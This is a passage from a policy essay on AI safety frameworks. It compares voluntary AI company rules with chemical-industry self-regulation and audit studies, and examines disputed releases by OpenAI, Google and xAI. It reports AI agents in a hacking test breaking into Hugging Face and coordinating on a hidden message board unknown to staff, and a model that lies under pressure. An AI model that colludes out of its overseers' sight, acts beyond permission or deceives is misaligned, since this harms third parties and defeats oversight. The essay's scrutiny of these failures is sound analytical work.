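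Risk can rise if outsiders check a narrower range of areas, even if they put in the same effort. In the earlier example, the company missed 50 dangerous flaws per 1,000 releases, and outsiders caught 20 of them. Suppose 25 of the 50 are in areas the company tests and 25 are elsewhere, and outsiders catch ten in each group. If they then concentrate on the company's areas, they might catch 14 there but only two elsewhere. The total caught would fall from 20 to 16, and the risk would rise from 3.0% to 3.4%. A count of published reviews would not show this change.

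Users and researchers may plausibly relax when they read assurances, but direct evidence of this is lacking. Researchers could look for evidence by comparing the topics of outside studies before and after companies published their frameworks. MIRI's critique is a counterexample, since MIRI used the companies' lists to work out what was missing.

### Commitments that outsiders can quote

A written commitment also makes scrutiny easier. An outsider can quote it, compare it with what the company does, and keep a copy in case the company changes it. Anthropic once promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Collman and colleagues noticed that the promise was missing from a later version, and reprinted the old wording. Researchers have also found disputed model releases by comparing companies' documents.

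The website studies also give clear examples of this. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated a company called Gratis Internet after users complained, and cleared it. The New York attorney general later sued the company, which had sold the names and contact details of 7.2 million users after promising in its privacy policy not to. The policy had falsely reassured those users, but the state could also judge the company's conduct against its specific promise. Edelman's study was possible because TRUSTe published a list of its members. After he circulated a draft, TRUSTe updated a public complaints record, which it had neglected since June 2004.

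Publication helps experts most when the promise is specific and somebody can act on a breach. New York's lawyers could check whether Gratis had sold data and take the company to court. A researcher can't easily check whether an AI company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and has no power to enforce the promise. Collman and colleagues complained that Google DeepMind had written only that its response to inadequate safeguards "may" involve putting development on hold. Outsiders can't catch the company breaking that promise, because the wording also allows development to continue.

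Experts don't always use what companies and authors disclose, either. *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don’t Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (Maderer, 2019) reports that academic reviewers who were told about authors' conflicts of interest made the same recommendations as reviewers who weren't. Turow and colleagues found that journalists who wrote about privacy rarely discussed privacy policies, though the evidence was anecdotal. AI companies' documents do get attention, including critiques from MIRI and the Simula researchers, but we can't tell from a few well-known critiques how many documents nobody has examined.

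So a policy could make experts more vigilant while making everyone else less so. Suppose users catch 20% of the flaws that escape the company and experts catch 25% of the rest, for a total of 40%, as in the earlier example. If users relax and catch only 10%, experts have to catch a third of the rest to keep the total at 40%. They might manage this if the company publishes detailed test results, but probably not if it publishes only general assurances.

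Experts can make up for users who stop reporting faults more easily than for users who stop taking precautions. If a researcher finds a flaw and the company fixes it, everyone benefits, including people who never read the model card. If the company doesn't fix it, a user who has given an AI agent access to a bank account is protected only if they hear about the flaw and withdraw that access.

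## Companies that adopt rules without changing: the record of self-regulation

Outsiders can safely relax about a company only if its conduct has improved enough. The best long record for judging whether voluntary rules achieve this comes from the American chemical industry, whose main trade association adopted a safety code in 1989. The government already required plants to report their toxic releases, so researchers could compare companies that had signed up to the code with those that hadn't.

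### Rules that stay on paper

The idea of symbolic adoption, or adopting a rule on paper only, goes back to a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organisations often set up departments and procedures because others expect a respectable organisation to have them. If the formal rules would get in the way of daily work, managers can keep the two apart, which sociologists call decoupling. Meyer and Rowan thought decoupling lasts because people take each other's good faith for granted and avoid inspecting too closely.

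Lee Clarke, another sociologist, described an extreme version in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Clarke's "fantasy documents" are plans for emergencies that nobody knows how to control, such as an enormous oil spill at sea. Their main effect is to reassure people that somebody is in charge. Parts of an AI safety framework could fit this description. The testing rules do not, because companies do run the tests. But in April 2025 OpenAI promised safeguards that would meet a Critical standard it had not yet written, which is closer to what Clarke described.

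Some companies adopt a rule they don't intend to follow. Others intend to follow it but never give their staff the time, money or authority to carry it out. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, count both as symbolic adoption, whether the cause is "conscious deception or naivete". Both leave the public equally exposed, but they need different remedies, because penalties can deter a company from pretending but do less for one that doesn't know how to keep its promise.

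King and Lenox also explain how a shared code can make it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones. Without a code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and those differences would help outsiders judge them. Once they all sign the same code, they look alike. Membership also protects a company after an accident, because it can cite the code as evidence that it wasn't negligent. Both effects help companies only if outsiders can't measure what each company does.

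### What Responsible Care asked of its members

American chemical manufacturers created Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster, in response to a collapse in public trust. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls also found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a single company's accident damaged them all. Jennifer Nash, who has studied codes like this one, finds that they appear in industries that citizens and governments consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

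The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. According to King and Lenox, these prescribed practices but set no level of performance. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

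Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outside party had to verify the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

AI safety frameworks resemble this design, since they usually leave the company to decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

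### Members did not clean up faster

King and Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with those expected of a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry.

The companies that took part at the start were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more for their size and type of business. Afterwards, they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox accounted for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were fairly confident that membership had not sped up improvement, but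 less sure that it had slowed it. The gap may have had other causes, such as members reporting their releases more fully than other companies or having already made the easiest cuts.

Over the same decade, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half. Members improved no faster than they had before 1990, while non-members improved faster than before. The association could still have presented its members' falling pollution as proof that the code worked. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outsiders' attention to companies that hadn't joined. They didn't test this, but if they are right, outsiders watched members less closely even though membership was no evidence of improvement.

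As with the 33/50 programme, companies that were going to clean up anyway may have been more likely to join, but so may companies that expected to struggle and wanted help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. The New Jersey pressure shouldn't affect pollution in Louisiana in any other way, so a change there is probably due to membership. The method fails if cleaning up one plant makes it cheaper to clean up another.

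In the published study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-member plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out between three and four years of progress. Members' pollution could still have fallen, but by less than it would have without membership. The exact figure depends on the data and methods, but neither the study nor its earlier draft found that the programme reduced pollution. In the draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to a plant's size, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect in most of their analyses and an increase in a few.

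There is evidence of both pretence and sincerity in Responsible Care. The earlier draft cites Givel, who used the association's confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. King and Lenox cite Nash and Howard's study of 16 facilities, which found that the programme had the most influence on companies that already had some environmental programme. The association may have wanted good publicity while some of its members' engineers took the codes seriously. An AI company could be divided in the same way, with a policy team that wants to avoid regulation and a testing team that wants to find dangerous flaws.

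### Members had fewer accidents

The same programme seems to have made plants safer. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again adjusting for companies' reasons for joining. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66. This gap leaves the size of the benefit uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year. This is strong evidence that the programme was not purely symbolic.

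One plausible explanation is that companies followed the parts of the code that served their own interests. An explosion injures a company's workers and wrecks its equipment, whereas people living nearby bear much of the harm from routine pollution. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, an AI company's framework could be effective against failures that would hurt the company, such as an AI agent damaging its internal systems, and largely symbolic against harms that fall on other people. A catastrophe would hurt the company too, but a company can't lose more than it is worth, so it has less reason than society does to prevent very large harms.

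In the example from the earlier model of AI risk, the company missed half of all dangerous flaws and outsiders caught 40% of those. If a framework reduced the flaws that escaped the company by very roughly 15%, as in the smaller accident estimate, outsiders could catch as few as 29% of them without raising the risk. If 16% more flaws escaped, as in the pollution estimate, outsiders would have to catch 48% to keep the risk from rising. A regulator who knew only that a company belonged to Responsible Care would have had good reason to be less vigilant about explosions, but no reason to be less vigilant about toxic releases.

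### Certification made little measurable difference

In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify its members, and the requirement took effect in 2005. Accredited firms did the audits, checking whether a company had a system for managing safety and pollution but not whether its emissions were below any particular level.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members with other chemical companies before and after the certification requirement. It found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect on the number or severity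 of accidents. Certification could have had an effect too small for these studies to detect. There may also have been less room to reduce accidents further if membership had already reduced them.

The industry's own figures are more favourable. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports that members have had 24% fewer of the most serious process safety events since 2017, and that auditors have carried out more than 2,000 audits since 2004. If the figures are accurate, safety has improved, but without a comparison with non-members they can't show that the programme or its audits caused the improvement. Members' pollution also fell in the 1990s, but membership did not speed up the decline.

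### When companies follow through

The American nuclear industry has a better record. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, its companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants and press them to improve. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who thought the institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had a government regulator behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice, the institute gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

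The nuclear industry also benefited from having few companies and from government regulation that limited competition between them, so a careful operator was less likely to lose business to a careless one. AI has few leading developers as well, but they compete fiercely.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed common features of successful programmes. Campaign groups or the threat of government regulation keep members in line, and somebody impartial, often a third party, checks compliance. The programmes also tend to have a forum where members can negotiate new rules as circumstances change. Companies often revise their AI frameworks, so they already have much of that flexibility, but outside pressure and impartial checks are harder for them to supply themselves.

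Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had formally committed to policing themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that signs up to escape a threat has achieved its aim once it has signed, but regular inspection gives companies a continuing reason to do the work.

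Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through on their voluntary commitments. These commitments therefore worked worst at the companies that most needed to improve, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

Inaraja Vera disagrees with the general view that voluntary programmes need binding rules behind them, and argues that in some cases the threat of future rules discourages people from joining. But this argument concerns government programmes that use persuasion and incentives, such as those that pay farmers to take land out of production. The farmers get something for taking part and the government can set conditions, whereas a company that writes its own safety framework has no such agreement with the government.

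### An audit that reassured falsely

A third-party audit is the usual remedy for symbolic adoption, but its value depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Starting in 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to have annual audits. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to measure pollution on three visits a year. As safeguards, the written rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

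Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
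- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but the researchers estimated that proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported readings they had not taken. Late in the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the readings from both groups of auditors with independent measurements. The figures below for all pollutants are derived from the researchers' statistical estimates.

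| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| All pollutants: readings within the limit, according to independent engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Airborne particles: readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73.0% | 39.1% |
| Airborne particles: readings just below the limit, according to independent engineers | 18.9% | 14.5% |

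Under the old system, auditors reported far more readings as legal than the engineers did. At least a third of their "legal" readings were therefore probably false, compared with about one in twelve under the reformed system. The auditors also tended to invent readings just under the limit, presumably because these would attract little attention.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one. This is strong evidence that the incentives changed their behaviour, rather than that the reform simply brought in more honest people. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that factories in the reformed system had reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest. The researchers made the four changes together, so they couldn't determine how much each contributed. Independent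 payment might have achieved little without the surprise checks.

Someone who took the old audits at face value would have thought Gujarat's factories much cleaner than they were. But the regulator already distrusted the audits and mostly reviewed them as a formality. The false readings hadn't made officials relax, but officials couldn't use the audits to find the worst polluters either. The experiment therefore shows that an audit can give false reassurance, but it doesn't show that the regulator was reassured.

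The reform also had a strong regulator behind it. In the year before the experiment, officials had cited about a quarter of the factories for violations and cut off water or electricity to about a tenth, so factories had reason to worry about an honest report. The auditors that AI companies have promised could be much weaker if nobody has to act on what they find. Responsible Care's experience also suggests that auditors should check results, such as whether safeguards stop attacks, as well as whether the company has a procedure for testing them.

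### Tobacco, oil and AI companies

After California's governor asked three academics in 2024 to advise on AI, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) drew lessons from the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where companies had known more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. The report recommended "trust but verify", with independent checks on what companies say about safety. Commenters objected that AI companies disclose much more than those industries did.

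The objection is right that it is unfair to treat AI companies as secretive in the way that tobacco companies were. Cigarette companies denied for decades that smoking caused cancer. By contrast, OpenAI announced before releasing its model Astra that the model might have reached the company's most serious cybersecurity threshold, and Anthropic has published test results that its critics used against it.

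But companies can disclose a great deal and still adopt rules symbolically. King and Lenox describe the chemical industry as one of the most closely measured in a country with elaborate public reporting rules. Despite this disclosure, Responsible Care's members didn't clean up faster than other companies. Researchers could discover this because the law required every large plant to report, whether or not its owner belonged to the programme, and because they could follow the same list of chemicals from year to year.

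Most AI disclosures don't allow this kind of comparison. Each company chooses its own tests, may change them between models, and can redact what it considers sensitive, as Anthropic did in the Risk Report that METR reviewed. Tobacco companies also published a reassuring promise in 1954, when they placed advertisements in hundreds of American newspapers pledging to co-operate with public health officials. Readers had no way to check whether the companies were keeping it.

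In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI, including testing before release and the effects of models in use. Companies have disclosed more since then, partly because of California's law. But how much they disclose matters less than whether outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its promises and with the conduct of companies that made none.

Adverse event reporting, which the California report recommends, would help with this. A public body would collect reports of harm that AI systems cause in use. If every developer had to report the same kinds of incident, researchers could compare companies with strong and weak frameworks, much as King and Lenox compared members and non-members. They would learn most about common failures, because catastrophes are too rare to count in this way. King and Lenox likewise judged major chemical accidents too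 rare to measure a company's performance.

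## Whether AI companies have followed their published policies

Researchers can't yet compare AI companies the way they compared chemical plants. The evidence on whether AI companies follow their policies comes mainly from close reading of documents and from a few disputed releases and pauses. Assessing a commitment means asking whether it is specific enough for outsiders to tell if the company broke it, whether the company kept it, and whether it changed what the company did. For example, a company could hardly break a promise to consider a pause, and keeping a promise to continue its existing tests would be easy but wouldn't make anyone safer.

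### How much the policies pin down

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers, all from the organisation SaferAI, gave quotations and reasons for each of their 780 scores, so companies can dispute specific scores.

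A framework loses marks for leaving a practice out as well as for describing it vaguely, so the findings about wording are a better guide to specificity than these scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could lower their standards after a rival did and still follow their policies.

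The researchers accept that low scores are partly to be expected in a young field. To find out how much better companies could already do, they calculated the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
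| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Inexperience is a poor excuse for the gap in governance, because appointing a senior executive to oversee risk requires no scientific advance. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Inexperience is a better excuse for vague analysis, where even the imaginary company scores only 39%. Companies may be vague about acceptable risk because they don't know how to measure it.

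Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to letting outsiders hold them to account. A vague policy can still guide a company's staff, but outsiders can rarely tell when the company has broken it. A lack of known violations is therefore weak evidence of good conduct unless the policy was specific.

### What the compliance scores measure

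*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* breaks the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the 16 companies that signed them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

A company earned a point only if the researchers found enough evidence in its own public documents by the end of 2024. A zero could mean the company had done nothing, or had done the work but published nothing about it. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting.

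The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. Their average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero is weaker evidence about a company's conduct here than in any other area, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves, and some signatories largely don't develop models.

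The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They may have scored higher because they do more than the others or only because they publish more, since a company could have raised its score by putting up a web page about work it was already doing. The researchers warn that a public commitment can make it look as if a company has taken significant action when nothing has changed, and they recommend that companies report what they did differently because of the commitment.

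The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public material and a questionnaire that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

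| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D− |

The risk assessment grade covers the tests a company ran rather than those it promised. If companies mostly didn't follow their frameworks, those with good frameworks might still have poor grades for testing. Among these five companies the two grades are close, which is mild evidence against a wide gap between what companies promise and what they do. The evidence is only mild because the same experts gave both grades, and a good impression of a company in one area could have influenced them in the other.

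The index's experts judged companies against an absolute standard rather than against their own policies, so a company could keep every promise in a weak framework and still fail. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a D− for their safety frameworks without having published one, largely because of the rules their government imposes. Finding out whether companies break their own rules requires comparing a particular rule with a particular release.

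### A dispute over what OpenAI's rule required

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public record of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of alleged violations. Its best-documented case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI did so as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed the warning levels in all three of the company's cyber tests.

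The 2025 framework's main requirements for a model at that level are that OpenAI protect it from theft, have safeguards against misuse before releasing it to customers, and have safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model that deceives its developers or acts without permission. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without them.

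OpenAI rejected the allegation, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

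The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in a column of OpenAI's framework that explains why cyber ability is dangerous. The safeguard itself, listed in the next column, has no such condition. Another table gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when the 2025 version was new, interpreted the rule the other way, describing cyber as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group whose founder was one of the seven experts behind the *AI Safety Index*, also thought the text was clear.

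The policy's wording supports the Midas Project on whether the safeguard depended on autonomy, but the group's account is unclear about what the safeguard was for. OpenAI had tied it to widespread use inside the company, so selling the model to customers would not alone have broken the rule. To establish a breach, an outsider would need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model and with what protection.

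OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It was unsure about both the model's cyber ability and its autonomy, but assumed the model had only the first. This can be defended, since the model had crossed every cyber warning level and, by OpenAI's account, had not shown autonomy in the substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

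OpenAI could have cited the lack of definitive evidence to keep the model below High, but it chose to apply the safeguards against misuse, so it did not simply ignore its policy. However, it interpreted the more burdensome part of the rule narrowly. The public learned of this interpretation from the system card, on the day OpenAI released the model. If the question goes to court, it will be under California's law on safety frameworks. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

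### Whether a rule applies to this model

Google's case also depends on what a rule covers. In its Frontier Safety Framework, the company promised to run evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that uses more computing time on hard problems. According to Model Republic, which published the Midas Project's account, the new version scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

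When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by that model's evaluations. Asked again, Google said that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that customers had used it for seven days without published risk evaluations.

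The inference is plausible but unproven. The two test scores aren't a fair measure of the change, because one is for a mode that takes longer to think. Comparing the old and new versions of Deep Think would be better. Still, in its first answer Google treated the name of the underlying model as decisive, whereas its policy refers to an increase in performance. If the second answer is true, Google may have kept its promise, since it had promised to evaluate the update and the quoted words don't mention publication. An outsider who saw only the first answer would have had good reason to think Google had skipped the tests.

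xAI's rule was much more precise. In August 2025 it published a framework with a limit on MASK, the test of whether a model lies under pressure. As Model Republic describes the rule, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code.

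This looks like the clearest breach of the three, although the account comes from the Midas Project and not from xAI's own documents. xAI had just finished writing the policy and could have exempted coding models in it, but the Midas Project's account mentions no exemption. The reason for the exemption is also weak, because lying could be more harmful in coding than in ordinary conversation. A coding model often works as an agent that changes files and runs programs, and a user may have only the model's own report of what it did.

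xAI later released a model called Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Model Republic calls this an honesty rate, but since it also puts the model just below the limit, it must mean the rate of dishonesty. The model complied with the rule, and it still lied in almost half of the test's cases. A limit can be easy to check and too lenient to be worth much. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, which would make even a strict limit ineffective.

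All three companies responded that the rule, or the need for new tests, didn't apply to the model in question. More precise thresholds wouldn't prevent such arguments. A company would also have to specify in advance which models a rule covers, or let somebody else decide. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's own Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether a model is covered.

These cases can't show how often companies break their rules, because the Midas Project looks for violations and has no reason to write up releases that went as promised. Outsiders could find the discrepancies by comparing published documents, but in each case the model was already in use by then. Finding a missing safeguard that late reduces the risk only if somebody makes the company fix it.

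### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The strongest evidence that companies do more than write policies is that OpenAI stopped or delayed a large amount of its own research in the months before it released Astra.

One reason was a security failure that OpenAI disclosed in July. AI agents taking a test of their hacking ability, called ExploitGym, had broken into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been working together for months before the attack, exchanging notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know existed. Astra was not involved in the attack. The other reason was the evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

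OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and a significant number of projects involving Astra stayed paused until they met new security requirements.

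OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It now wants its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's pause might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. OpenAI's willingness to stop training its most valuable products suggests that its safety work is not purely symbolic. However, its promises were not strong enough to force the pause. By June, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was one of four companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, yet it did pause unilaterally two months later.

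### How much of the pause the framework explains

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, which is true of part of the slowdown. The date of each step and the reasons OpenAI gave for it make it possible to separate the framework's influence from that of the Hugging Face attack.

| What OpenAI did | When | Main reason | Did the framework require it? |
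|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the attack | The attack | No explicit rule |
| Paused reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks, over by 18 August | The attack | No explicit rule |
| Paused Astra work that lacked stricter controls | From 7 August | Possible Critical ability | Yes |
| Held back its largest training run | Until 28 August | Both | In part |
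| Delayed Astra's release to strengthen safeguards | Until 3 September | Critical ability | Yes |

The two-week pause has attracted the most attention, but the framework explains little of it. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it must have begun by about 4 August. The company did not conclude that it could not rule out Critical ability until the night of 6 August. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the pause had followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to make its training systems more secure.

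The framework did require OpenAI to secure models at the High level during development, and the attack arguably showed that OpenAI had failed to do so. But the framework had no rule that such a failure should stop training. Even without a published policy, a company whose agents had just attacked another company would have had strong reasons to stop and repair its systems, because it had to worry about lawsuits, angry customers and a second attack.

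The new monitoring fits the same explanation. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated Sol as High, so a rule for Critical models can't explain the monitoring.

The framework does better at explaining the delay to Astra's release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without permission or instructions from a malicious customer. Yet much of OpenAI's work on Astra in August was meant to stop malicious customers. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help from people trying to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The attack gave OpenAI little reason to strengthen refusals or restrict access, but the framework required strong safeguards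 against misuse for a model with such abilities. A company without a framework might have done some of this anyway to protect its reputation.

The framework probably also affected how OpenAI made its decision public. The company had defined the Critical threshold long before and promised to act on it. It announced its doubts about Astra the day after forming them, weeks before it was sure. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's explanation begins "we always said we would take action". Staff who want to delay a profitable model have a stronger case if their employer has already publicly promised to do so, though a company can also quote an old promise to justify a decision it made for other reasons.

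Other motives could have mattered too. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might want to look responsible after an embarrassing security failure, but it might equally want to avoid any delay. Anthropic also had a framework, and that same month it insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Only OpenAI had suffered the Hugging Face attack, so one would expect this difference if the attack was the main reason for the pause in training. Anthropic may also have had better safeguards.

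### Whether OpenAI kept its rule on Critical models

OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt development of a Critical model until it had set a standard for the safeguards. It instead paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its new controls, which was less than a literal reader of the framework might have expected.

If the new controls amounted to the missing Critical standard, the rule allowed OpenAI to continue any work that met them. If they were only a first step towards that standard, OpenAI should have stopped all work. In February, it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule the ability out. The same was true of Astra, which weakens any defence that OpenAI had not yet found Astra to be Critical on 7 August.

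OpenAI also did not finish revising the framework before a model reached Critical, as it had expected to. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was still in progress, and OpenAI was still applying the 2025 thresholds when it designated Astra as Critical two weeks later. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had only expected to finish by then and had not promised to. But anyone counting on finished rules for Critical models would have found OpenAI still working them out when such a model was already in development.

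The Hugging Face attack poses a bigger problem for people who took the framework as a full account of the danger. OpenAI reserves its strictest rules for models rated Critical, and no model had yet received that rating. OpenAI has since tested the safeguards that protected its public products at the time and believes they would have prevented the attack. If so, its public products were better protected than its own research systems. Before the attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

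In the February dispute, which was also about safeguards for use inside the company, OpenAI argued that its framework did not require protection against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex. A stricter reading might not have prevented the attack, which involved a different model, and a test of hacking ability may not count as large-scale internal deployment. Even so, the Midas Project had asked about the right kind of safeguard five months before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. An official or customer who accepted OpenAI's answer in February would have stopped asking about a real weakness.

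OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. It deserves credit for saying so, but this also means the framework had given outsiders an incomplete picture of the protection they could expect.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

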